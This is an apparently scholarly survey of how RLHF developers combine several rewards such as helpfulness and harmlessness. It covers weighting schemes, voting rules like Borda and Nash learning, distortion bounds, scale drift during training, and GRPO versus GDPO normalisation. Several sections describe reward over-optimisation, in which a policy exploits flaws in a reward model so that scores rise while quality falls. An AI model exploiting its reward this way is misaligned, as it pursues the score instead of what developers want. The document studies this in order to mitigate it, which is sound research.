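Some developers start from ratings instead of comparisons. For *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA had annotators rate replies on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model that predicts all five ratings still needs weights to combine them into one score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* that earlier work with these ratings searched a grid of weights for the best benchmark score. This fits the weights to overall preferences, but it risks tuning the model to the benchmark used to evaluate it.

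Li and colleagues propose a method, ENCORE, that needs no search. A language model rates replies from 0 to 1 on ten safety rules, and each rule's weight is proportional to

exp(−H/2)

where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values. On about 70,000 pairs, rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the reply people preferred (a correlation of −0.93). On the safety part of the benchmark RewardBench, ENCORE chose correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a small network trained to set the weights.

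Li and colleagues support this with a theorem that a rule whose ratings are unrelated to people's choices would get almost no weight in a Bradley–Terry fit. But a rule whose ratings are spread evenly can still predict choices perfectly, so high entropy alone doesn't make a rule useless. ENCORE's weights don't correct for a change of unit. Doubling all of a rule's ratings leaves their entropy and the rule's weight unchanged, so the rule's influence doubles. The method works because every rule uses the same scale from 0 to 1. It gives more weight to reliable rules, which aren't necessarily the important ones.

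The correlation between an attribute's rating and overall helpfulness is an unreliable measure of how much people care about that attribute, because it also depends on how much the attribute varies across replies. For coherence, the correlation fell from 0.63 in *HelpSteer* to 0.50 in *HelpSteer2*. Stronger models wrote the later replies, and most were coherent, so coherence had less chance to affect the ratings. The correlation could therefore have fallen even if annotators cared about coherence as much as before.

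Decision analysts such as Ralph Keeney have long warned that a weight means nothing without a stated range. They recommend swing weighting, which asks people to imagine an option at the bottom of every range and choose which one they would raise to the top first, instead of asking how important safety is. That swing gets 100 points, and people rate the other swings against it.

In the chemicals example, suppose someone gives 100 points to raising harmlessness from 0 to 3 and 80 points to raising helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each unit of harmlessness is then worth 33.3 points and each unit of helpfulness 20, a ratio of 1.67, so C wins. If the harmlessness scores double, the range becomes 0 to 6 and the result is the same.

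If the original harmlessness range is extended down to −4, the score of the dangerous reply E, it covers seven points instead of three. A consistent person would then raise their rating of the harmlessness swing from 100 to 233. Someone who thinks only that safety matters a bit more than helpfulness may again answer 100 to 80. The weight of one harmlessness point relative to one helpfulness point then falls to 0.71, and A, the least safe of the original three replies, wins.

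### Prices for improvements

Annotators can also state how much better one reply is than another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need such data. The proof of their impossibility theorem considers two models, one that gives better medical advice on one prompt and one that writes better prose on another. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would label every comparison identically, so any training method using only these labels would give them the same model, even though one of them would prefer the other model. The same argument applies if helpfulness and harmlessness replace the two prompts.

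They hired five annotators and collected over 25,000 judgements of the most an annotator would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical, and in some cases annotators instead measured improvements against a reference improvement worth 1. Giving an amount took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better reply. The amount was 6.34 for one pair, where the worse reply to a programming question was just an error code, and 0.13 for another, where both replies correctly explained "nuclear family".

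Training then fits the score gap to the stated amount w by minimising

(r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)²

On held-out judgements, this gave a squared error 56% lower than training on the choices alone. The test favours the new data because the choices-only model was not trained on amounts, and a wrong overall scale also increases squared error. Still, the amounts were consistent enough for a model to learn from. The table compares policies trained directly on each kind of data.

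| Test | Choices only | Stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the model the annotator prefers overall | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference was mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Beats GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first row is the strongest evidence because it measures the trade-off directly. The two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge each model as a whole, and the difference was statistically significant. The other rows come from training a 7-billion-parameter model. There, using the amounts shifted effort from style to more valuable improvements but didn't make the model right more often. Both models lost nearly every comparison on Arena-Hard, so the gain there is large only in relative terms.

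Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation before pooling them. This makes sense because a rich annotator may offer ten times as much as a poor one for the same improvement. But it assumes that all the annotators cared equally about the pairs they saw, so it inflates the amounts of someone who saw mostly trivial differences. Whitfill and Slocum's proof that rescaling is harmless applies to one constant for one set of preferences, so it doesn't cover pooling, which uses a different constant for each person.

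When two rewards are combined, the effect of this division depends on who sets the prices. If the same annotators price improvements in both helpfulness and harmlessness, dividing all of a person's amounts by one number preserves that person's exchange rate between the two. If separate teams price them, the division gives each reward a similar spread, which amounts to standardising them. Whitfill and Slocum asked for one overall amount per pair, so they tested neither arrangement.

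### Cheaper signals of strength

Annotators also reveal strength of preference without being asked, for example by choosing quickly. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to use such signals without assuming an exact relationship between speed and strength:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the signal means roughly the same thing, such as all those by one annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest, for instance from the fastest choice to the slowest.
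3. Add an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model so that its score gaps reproduce this ranking.

Step 4 treats the ranking as a series of draws, where each comparison's chance of being drawn next is proportional to exp(score gap). The imaginary comparison at the bottom of the ranking pushes the other gaps above zero, so the preferred reply gets the higher score. With one real comparison in a group, the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

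In simulations where annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry training while using only 61 to 83% as much data. A method that predicted the response times themselves did worse than one that ignored them. On real language data, using agreement between annotators helped, but using response times did not.

ResponseRank improves the spacing of scores within one reward, but it doesn't supply an exchange rate between two rewards. If helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are in separate groups, the score gaps for one can't be compared with the gaps for the other. Ranking both kinds of comparison together would make the gaps comparable, but only if an equally quick choice, or an equally large majority, meant an equally important difference.

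### Pooled choices and the Borda count

A developer who distrusts all these measures of strength might use only the choices. Standard Bradley–Terry training on the pooled choices of people who disagree already does something close to this, because it ranks replies by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give the proof for unlimited data and a reward model that can give every reply its own score. Training stops improving the score of reply y when

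actual chance that y beats a random candidate = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over candidates z

The left side is the Borda score and the right side increases with r(y), so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

The result can differ from the reply with the highest average reward. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths:

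| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time because, in each comparison, two of the three types slightly prefer it. Bradley–Terry training therefore ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours replies that many people find acceptable, which can be a reasonable compromise but can also favour bland replies over distinctive ones.

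Before training the reward model, some developers record only which reply in each pair most annotators preferred, discarding even the size of the majority. This produces a different voting rule called Copeland's rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A single score per reply can't represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer X to Y 55% of the time, Y to Z 60% and Z to X 65%. Every reply loses to another, even though each annotator may be consistent. Any ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities.

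Nash learning from human feedback trains the policy on the comparisons without turning them into scores. It looks for the policy with the best result against its toughest opponent:

maximise over π the lowest value, over all rival policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

The probability on the right is the chance that an annotator prefers a reply from π to one from π′. If one reply beats every other, the solution always produces that reply. Otherwise it randomises, and economists call the result a maximal lottery. For the circle above, the solution produces X a third of the time, Y half the time and Z a sixth of the time. Each of the three replies wins 50% of the time against this mixture.

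When there are only a few possible replies, a linear program can find the mixture. Language models have too many possible replies for that, so developers train the policy against opponents drawn from its own earlier versions, with a KL penalty on both the policy and its opponents. Exact duplicates of a reply don't change the total probability of that answer, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still affect the mixture.

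The method needs no zero or unit for any reward. In this example, however, its answer can change when the same question is repeated, and it sometimes returns Z, which loses to Y by 20 percentage points.

### How much average utility rankings can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what a method loses by learning only from choices. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and prefers a reply with utility u to one with utility v with probability σ(k(u − v)). A larger k means more consistent choices. (They write β for k, but it has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the highest possible value of

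best achievable average utility / average utility under the method

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that in the worst case users get a third of what they could have had. The table gives the bounds for large k and unlimited data.

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |
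| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Standard RLHF | Between about k and a multiple of k² | Grows at least exponentially with k |

Nash learning therefore gives the best possible guarantee from one comparison per user. Standard RLHF has at least twice the distortion without a KL limit and can have far more with one. If the two replies in a comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed k.

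The guarantee for Nash learning follows from one inequality. The margin by which a user favours u over v, meaning the chance of choosing u minus the chance of choosing v, satisfies

margin ≤ (k/2) · u − (2σ(k) − 1) · v

Let u be the utility of a reply from the trained policy and v that of a reply from the best policy, and average over users and replies. No policy beats the trained one, so the average margin is at least zero. Rearranging gives

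best average / trained average ≤ k / (2(2σ(k) − 1))

This is 1.08 at k = 1 and 2.53 at k = 5, so users are sure to get at least 92% of the best average at k = 1 and at least 39% at k = 5.

Distortion grows with k because more consistent choices carry less information about how strongly users prefer one option. Suppose 60% of users value X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 40% value Y at 1 and X at 0. Y has the higher average value, 0.40 compared with 0.12 for X. At k = 5, the first group often chooses Y by mistake and the second almost never chooses X, so Y wins 56% of comparisons. At k = 50, almost no one chooses by mistake, so X wins 60% of comparisons. A method that follows the majority then picks X, which gives users less than a third of the average value they would get from Y.

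Asking each user for more than one comparison can help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the proportion of each type of user.

Another option is to give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the same guarantee to every group in a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. They also prove that the loss nearly disappears within a group whose members share a favourite reply, if the KL limit allows the policy to give it. In a test on people's ratings of only four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, both of which are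 mild.

These results still depend on a common scale. Although the methods themselves don't need one, they are ranked by averaging utilities between 0 and 1, which assumes that everyone's scale has the same zero and the same unit. Gölz and colleagues also assume that all users are equally consistent.

### Rankings of rewards

These results all concern people who disagree about whole replies. A developer with separate helpfulness and harmlessness models could apply the same rules by treating each reward as a voter, but two voters are too few to settle a conflict. Helpfulness ranks the chemical replies A, B, C and harmlessness ranks them C, B, A, so every comparison is a tie. The Borda scores are equal, and every policy that writes only these three replies is a maximal lottery. If helpfulness gets 51% of the vote, it wins every conflict, which makes it a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem.

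Adding a third reward is no better here. Because the first two always cancel, a minor reward for tidy formatting would decide every comparison.

Adding another reply can break the tie in the Borda count. C comes first if we add the safe but useless reply D, but A and B tie for first if we add the dangerous reply E instead.

The developer could make the size of each gap matter by having each reward vote for the better reply with probability σ(gap). A then beats C 54% of the time and also beats B, so Nash learning picks A. But if the developer doubles the harmlessness scores, C beats both A and B, and Nash learning picks C. So the vote depends on the rewards' units, as the weighted sum did.

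Using only the rankings avoids this reversal but also discards the size of the differences. The bread recipes differ by only 0.01 points of harmlessness but have the same two rankings as the chemical replies, so any rule that uses only those rankings must treat a trivial difference in safety the same as a serious one.

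## Whether reward scales hold still during training

A developer who sets weights before training, whether from standard deviations or from annotators' judgements about trade-offs, assumes that a point on each reward will be worth as much at the end as at the start. If the scales change, the developer has to keep remeasuring them, switch to a rule that doesn't depend on the rewards' units, or compare finished policies by their outputs.

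Reward scales can shift during training for three reasons. The policy drifts towards replies unlike those the reward model learned from. The scores of its replies become more similar on some rewards than on others, which changes the spread that many methods use as a unit. Developers also often retrain the reward models between rounds, which gives each one a new zero and a new unit.

### Scores that rise without any gain in quality

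As the policy moves towards replies that the reward model overrates, reward scores can keep rising after the replies have stopped improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton gave the standard demonstration in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and training other reward models on its choices. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then stalled or fell as optimisation continued.

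In a weighted sum, an error in one reward model can offset a real loss on another objective. Suppose the helpfulness model scores bulleted lists one point too high. With equal weights, a policy that switches to lists can lose a point on harmlessness without lowering its total, even though it is no more helpful than before.

Newer experiments have found the same rise and fall. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy on small reward models and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that overall performance rose and then fell during training.

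In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models to pick the better of two. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the results. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses) peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons against the policy at step 460. The judges used in training only picked winners, so replacing scores with rankings does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

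Accuracy on a fixed test set also poorly predicts how long a reward stays meaningful. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on existing stories, but training with judges that answered directly led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

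Reward models improve slowly with more preference data. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to choose among up to 8,192 sampled replies. The best gold score they could reach grew with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. They did not train a policy, but if the pattern carries over to policy training, a reward model trained on much less data than the other will become unreliable sooner, and a balance between the two that was right early in training will then be wrong.

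A short training run can avoid over-optimisation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. When a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 100 steps with this estimate as its reward, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy. The researchers could check this because the questions had an answer key, which helpfulness and harmlessness don't have.

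### A spread that changes as the policy improves

Even a perfect reward model wouldn't keep a standardised scale still. Suppose a reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a share p of the replies to a prompt pass. The mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so after standardising, the gap between a pass and a fail is

(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) − (0 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

| Share that pass | Standard deviation | Score for a pass | Score for a fail | Gap |
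|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.3 | −3.0 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.1 | −9.9 | 10.1 |

Suppose a developer gives equal weights to two such checks, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and half the replies pass each. Failing either check lowers the combined reward by the same amount. If training raises the harmlessness pass rate to 99% while helpfulness stays at 50%, failing the harmlessness check lowers the reward five times as much as failing the helpfulness check, even though the developer hasn't changed the weights.

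Some developers might welcome that change, since failures also become rarer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO's update on a prompt is the group's standard deviation times a direction that leads from the failed replies towards the passing ones. The standard deviation is about 0.1 at a 99% pass rate and 0.5 at a 50% pass rate, so the total push towards passing is a fifth as strong at 99%, even though each failure counts five times as much. Without the division by the standard deviation, the push would fall to about a twenty-fifth. That may be too little for some rewards. When Liu and colleagues dropped the division in a tool-calling task, the format reward never improved.

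Real groups are small, which limits the gap but makes it erratic. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one reply differs from the rest, the standard deviation is 0.33 in a group of 8 and 0.24 in a group of 16, so the gap can't exceed about 3.0 and 4.1 respectively. If 99% of replies pass, 92% of groups of eight contain no failure, and the reward has no effect in those groups. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, the replies would all pass or all fail in 44% of groups of eight.

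The mixed groups also give a biased estimate of the pass rate. One failure among eight replies suggests a pass rate of 87.5% when the true rate may be 99%. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that standardising rescales this kind of bias without removing it.

Standardising rewards can cancel a bonus as well as a coefficient. Raychev and colleagues gave their reasoning judges a bonus for choosing the same story whichever one came first. Within a group, the bonus either doubled the reward for every correct verdict or changed nothing. Standardising removes that doubling, so the bonus had practically no effect on training.

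*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of two rewards changing at different speeds. The team trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for correct format, and tracked each reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). The correctness reward's coefficient fell to nearly zero by about steps 20 to 35, while the format reward's stayed much higher for most of the run.

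This is good evidence that rewards settle at different times, but it doesn't isolate the change in spread, because the coefficient also falls when the mean rises and the standard deviation stays the same. A pass-or-fail reward has a coefficient of 4.4 when 5% of replies pass and 1 when half do, although its standard deviation is more than twice as large in the second case. Both of He and colleagues' rewards were also rule-based, with known limits, so the result isn't direct evidence about learned scores.

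### A new zero and unit after retraining

Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting comparisons of the latest policy's replies and training a new reward model. Wolf and colleagues repeated this for four rounds. The gold score improved with each round, but by less each time. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. In the later rounds, the score no longer collapsed at high KL divergence.

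Training a new reward model to correct one kind of drift introduces another. Each new model started from the same base with a random final layer, and Bradley–Terry training does not make its zero or unit match the previous model's. If the new harmlessness scores happened to be twice as large, reply C would again replace A as the preferred reply in the household chemicals example.

Wolf and colleagues did not measure how reward scales change during training. They standardised the reward functions before comparing them, so that two functions that rank policies in the same order would count as equal. That is sensible for studying one reward, but it removes the changes in scale that matter when several rewards are added together.

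A developer can easily correct much of the change in scores by scoring one fixed set of replies with the old and new reward models, then shifting and rescaling the new scores to match the old ones. This works only to the extent that the two models' scores differ by a shift and a scale factor. If the new model has learned to detect subtle dangers, no single shift and scale factor will make its scores agree with the old ones, and the developer would have to choose the reward's weight again.

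Some recalibrations barely affect training. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) trained 16 models with different versions of a linear correction to the reward. One constant in the correction ranged from 0.59 to 0.72, based on how much it had varied across repeated calibrations. The version used in training made almost no difference to the models' results, while changing the calibration used to score them afterwards made a much larger difference. The experiment varied the calibration of only one reward, so it didn't test the balance between several.

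Few measurements exist of how reward scales change when a policy is trained on several learned rewards at once. The closest are in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses one preference model to score replies on several learned dimensions. Through the first pass over the data, each dimension's share of the variance stayed close to its starting value. In longer runs, the variance began to concentrate on one dimension. Policies trained with a 2-billion-parameter preference model got worse from the second pass, and those trained with an 8-billion-parameter model got worse from the third. A controller that moved weight back to the other dimensions kept both groups improving over the same passes. These results suggest that fixed weights may be adequate for a short run, but they don't show how far the scales of separately trained helpfulness and harmlessness models would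 move.

### Frozen and running statistics

The simplest way to keep the trade-off between rewards constant during training is to standardise each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, as Ichihara and colleagues did for translation. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) does this for a medical chatbot. It calculates the mean and standard deviation from the starting policy's replies and limits each standardised score to a range such as −5 to 5. Within that range, a one-point change in one raw reward always offsets the same number of raw points in another.

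Frozen statistics don't adjust as the policy changes, though. Once a reward is five starting standard deviations above its starting mean, further gains have no effect. If the replies come to score nearly the same on some reward, the remaining differences have little influence, which is a problem if they reflect rare but serious failures rather than noise. Freezing the statistics also doesn't reduce over-optimisation.

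Running statistics follow the policy with a delay. After each batch, the developer might update the mean by the rule

new mean = 0.99 · old mean + 0.01 · batch mean

and treat the variance the same way. This smooths out odd batches, but after 15 steps the estimate still gives 86% of its weight to what came before. In He and colleagues' run, correctness went from informative to nearly constant in a few dozen steps, so these statistics would have been out of date for much of that time. A faster update would track the change more closely and be noisier. Either way, the same reply can earn a different reward next week. *Quark Medical Alignment* rejects running statistics because it expects large swings early in training to destabilise the policy.

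*DCPO* (2025) combines the two approaches for a single reward, using statistics from both the latest group and all replies to the same prompt so far. A group whose replies all get the same reward can still produce an update, because that reward can differ from earlier ones. The statistics from early training come from a weaker policy, so they are partly out of date.

PopArt, which Hado van Hasselt and colleagues introduced in 2016, solves a problem that running statistics cause for the value network, a model that some training algorithms use to predict future reward. When the mean and standard deviation change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, the network's normalised predictions suddenly refer to a different scale. PopArt adjusts the weights w and the constant b in its last layer:

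w′ = wσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

PopArt's correction keeps the value network's prediction in raw units the same when the mean and standard deviation are updated. For example, if the mean goes from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 2, a normalised prediction of 2 becomes −0.5, and both correspond to a raw score of 4. The exchange rate between rewards still changes whenever the standard deviation changes for one reward and not another. GRPO doesn't need the correction because it has no value network.

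### Bounded scores and centred reward models

The plain sigmoid σ(r − r_ref), which did best in Fu and colleagues' tests, limits the effect of a runaway score, because no reply can get more than 0.5 above the reference reply. But a small raw gain then adds 14 times as much reward at the reference score as it does four points above it, so training does little to push the policy from good replies to excellent ones.

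If the developer standardises each reward within its group after applying the sigmoid, dividing by the standard deviation stretches the flattened differences out again and removes most of the protection.

A centring loss works on the reward model instead. While training on comparisons, the developer adds a small penalty proportional to

(r(x, y) + r(x, y′))²

Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues used a penalty of this kind in 2023. It pulls the average score of each compared pair towards zero without constraining the gap between the two scores. This gives every prompt a similar zero, which helps with rules that need one, such as thresholds and products. It doesn't set the unit, and the zero means "as good as the average reply in the training data". The penalty applies only to replies in that data, so scores can still drift far from zero once the policy writes different ones.

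### Averaging several reward models

Reward models tend to give more extreme scores to unfamiliar replies. Models trained in slightly different ways make different mistakes on these replies, so averaging should cancel some of them. An ensemble averages the models' scores, which requires running every model on every reply. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the models' parameters instead, so only one model has to run. On summarisation, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging up to ten models delayed the eventual decline in quality but did not prevent it.

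Wolf and colleagues found less benefit from averaging reward models from successive rounds. With small reward models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the parameters clearly beat using the latest model. One possible reason is that the models' scales differed, which is the problem averaging was meant to ease. The mean of raw scores gives the most influence to the model with the widest spread. They also tried taking the lowest score from any model, which assumes that the models' zeros match as well as their scales. Both approaches improved with larger reward models.

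In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on prompts from a different source than their training data. Gold scores fell for two existing methods designed to resist over-optimisation, one during policy training and the other when picking the best of many samples. Their own model learns a Bradley–Terry score and ratings of several qualities from shared internal features, and its gold scores rose in both tests. Using the Bradley–Terry score alone worked about as well as averaging it with the ratings. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without deciding how to weigh the Bradley–Terry score, whose unit depends on annotator noise, against points on a rating scale.

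None of these methods prevents over-optimisation entirely, so stopping early also helps. *Rufus-Air* trains on its learned reward last, which gives the policy less time to exploit it.

### Weights that change during training

Some developers let the weights move on purpose. Wang, Chen and colleagues multiply the weight of each standardised reward by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how far the reward's average has risen from its minimum towards its maximum, and γ sets the strength of the effect. He and colleagues make each weight proportional to the reward's coefficient of variation. If the batch and the group have the same statistics, this has a simple result for standardised rewards:

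(standard deviation / mean) · (r − mean) / standard deviation = (r − mean) / mean

The standard deviations cancel, and the mean becomes the unit. The table shows both rules applied to a pass-or-fail reward, assuming the same pass rate on every prompt. It omits factors that affect all rewards alike.

| Share that pass | Gap with a fixed weight | Weight (1 − s)^γ, with γ = 1 | Weight by coefficient of variation |
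|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |

With γ = 1, a failure is penalized a tenth as much at a 99% pass rate as at 50%. That is reasonable for format, where the last few errors hardly matter, but risky for safety, where they may matter most. Setting γ to 1/2 instead would keep the gap between 1.4 and 1.0. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't protect earlier gains, so a reward that has nearly reached its maximum can fall again.

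They also calculate when the changed weights turn encouragement into discouragement. Suppose a reply has an advantage of 1.5 on a reward that is 90% of the way to its maximum and −1 on another that is halfway there. With equal starting weights, the total changes sign at

γ = log(1.5) / log(0.5/0.1) = 0.25

Any larger γ makes the policy less likely to write that reply.

The coefficient of variation needs a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score in the household chemicals example raises the mean from 2 to 5 and cuts the coefficient from 0.41 to 0.16. He and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest measuring learned rewards from the lowest score in the batch. The weight then depends on the lowest-scoring reply the policy happens to sample. When they apply the weights to raw rewards instead of standardised ones, the unit matters as well.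 If A, B and C are the whole batch, A wins on the original scores, but C wins if the harmlessness scores are doubled, because doubling leaves both coefficients, and therefore the weights, unchanged.

In their tool-calling tests, the method raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points over fixed weights and added less than 3% to the training time. They also tested a method from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), which sets the weights by comparing the rewards' gradients. This second method gave similar accuracy, but each step took more than two and a half times as long.

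*What to Edit Next* (2026) takes a more cautious approach in a system that suggests image edits. It uses moving averages to adjust the weights on length and diversity, and leaves its other three weights unchanged. A developer could likewise adjust the weights on style and format while keeping a chosen balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Changing every weight can make training unstable. *Quark Medical Alignment* first tried to keep all rewards' contributions equal. Each reward's contribution was its weight times its average score, as a share of the total. The policy learned good format quickly, so the controller cut the weight on format. The policy then forgot the format, and the weight went up again. Between steps 200 and 400, the policy almost stopped using its image search. The frozen statistics may have made this worse, because they set each reward's average to about zero at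 the start, so each share began as one tiny number divided by another.

The replacement gives more weight to rewards that are below a target and less to rewards that duplicate one another. For instance, two identical helpfulness models would each get half weight if they were uncorrelated with everything else. On 100 difficult medical questions, doctors found 9 severe errors in answers from the model trained this way, compared with 21 for the equal-contribution method. The developers had to choose a target for every reward, and those targets now partly determine the balance between rewards, as the weights did before.

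## How much the combination rule changes behaviour

In experiments that keep the rewards fixed and vary only the combination rule, the effect on the trained model's behaviour ranges from nothing measurable to 23 percentage points of accuracy on mathematics problems. The size of the effect depends largely on how much the rewards conflict. If one reply scores higher than another on every reward, the weighted sum, the minimum and (for positive scores) the product all rank it higher, so these rules can rank two replies differently only when the rewards conflict.

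### Adding first or standardising first

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, standardises each reward within the group before adding them, as MO-GRPO does. They argue mainly that adding the rewards first loses information. Suppose the model writes two replies, each reply gets a 0 or 1 on each of two rewards, and the first reply scores 0 on both.

| Second reply | Totals | Advantages if added first (GRPO) | Advantages if standardised first (GDPO) |
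|---|---|---|---|
| Passes one check | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Passes both checks | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Totals of 0 and 2 are twice as far apart as totals of 0 and 1, but their standard deviation is also twice as large. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so it treats the two cases identically. GDPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up. Each check that separates the replies then contributes 0.71, so passing both counts twice as much as passing one. GDPO then standardises over the whole batch, which keeps that ratio.

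Both methods favour the same reply here, and only the size of the update differs. Liu and colleagues also describe three replies that each pass exactly one of the two checks, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO also gives them zero, although Liu and colleagues expect it to distinguish them. Each reply's two standardised scores cancel, as they would in a group containing identical Japanese translations and identical English ones.

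In the tool-calling task, two Qwen2.5 models were each trained five times with GRPO and five times with GDPO. The smaller model's average accuracy rose from 17.9% before training to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. Its share of correctly formatted answers rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the larger model, GDPO led by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 points on format. Either method therefore produced most of the improvement.

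For mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. AIME is the hardest of the five benchmarks.

| Model | AIME accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO's average lead on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 3.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 0.3 points |

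GDPO also left fewer AIME answers over the length limit than GRPO did. For the 7B model, the figures were 0.2% and 2.1%. But 86% of that model's AIME answers were too long before training, so adding a length reward changed its behaviour far more than the choice of method did. Both methods left all three models less accurate on AIME than before training. GDPO's large lead on the smallest model is partly due to the GRPO run losing accuracy after about 400 of its 500 steps.

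On programming problems with three rewards, the two methods passed nearly the same share of tests. GDPO's share of over-long answers was 3 to 4 percentage points lower, and its share of programs with bugs was up to 2 points lower.

The effect was much larger in image captioning. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three equally weighted continuous rewards, for accuracy, completeness and fluency. Standardising the rewards before adding them raised the model's score on a benchmark for correct and complete descriptions from 43.3 to 52.0. Adding them first lowered the score to 38.0, and the captions also became less useful for answering questions and lost more comparisons against other models' captions. All three rewards ranged from 0 to 1, so a shared range didn't prevent the problem.

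### Whether weights express priorities

A developer who cares more about correctness than brevity would normally lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditional length reward, which a short answer earns only if it is correct. Each cell gives AIME accuracy, then the share of answers over the length limit.

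| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
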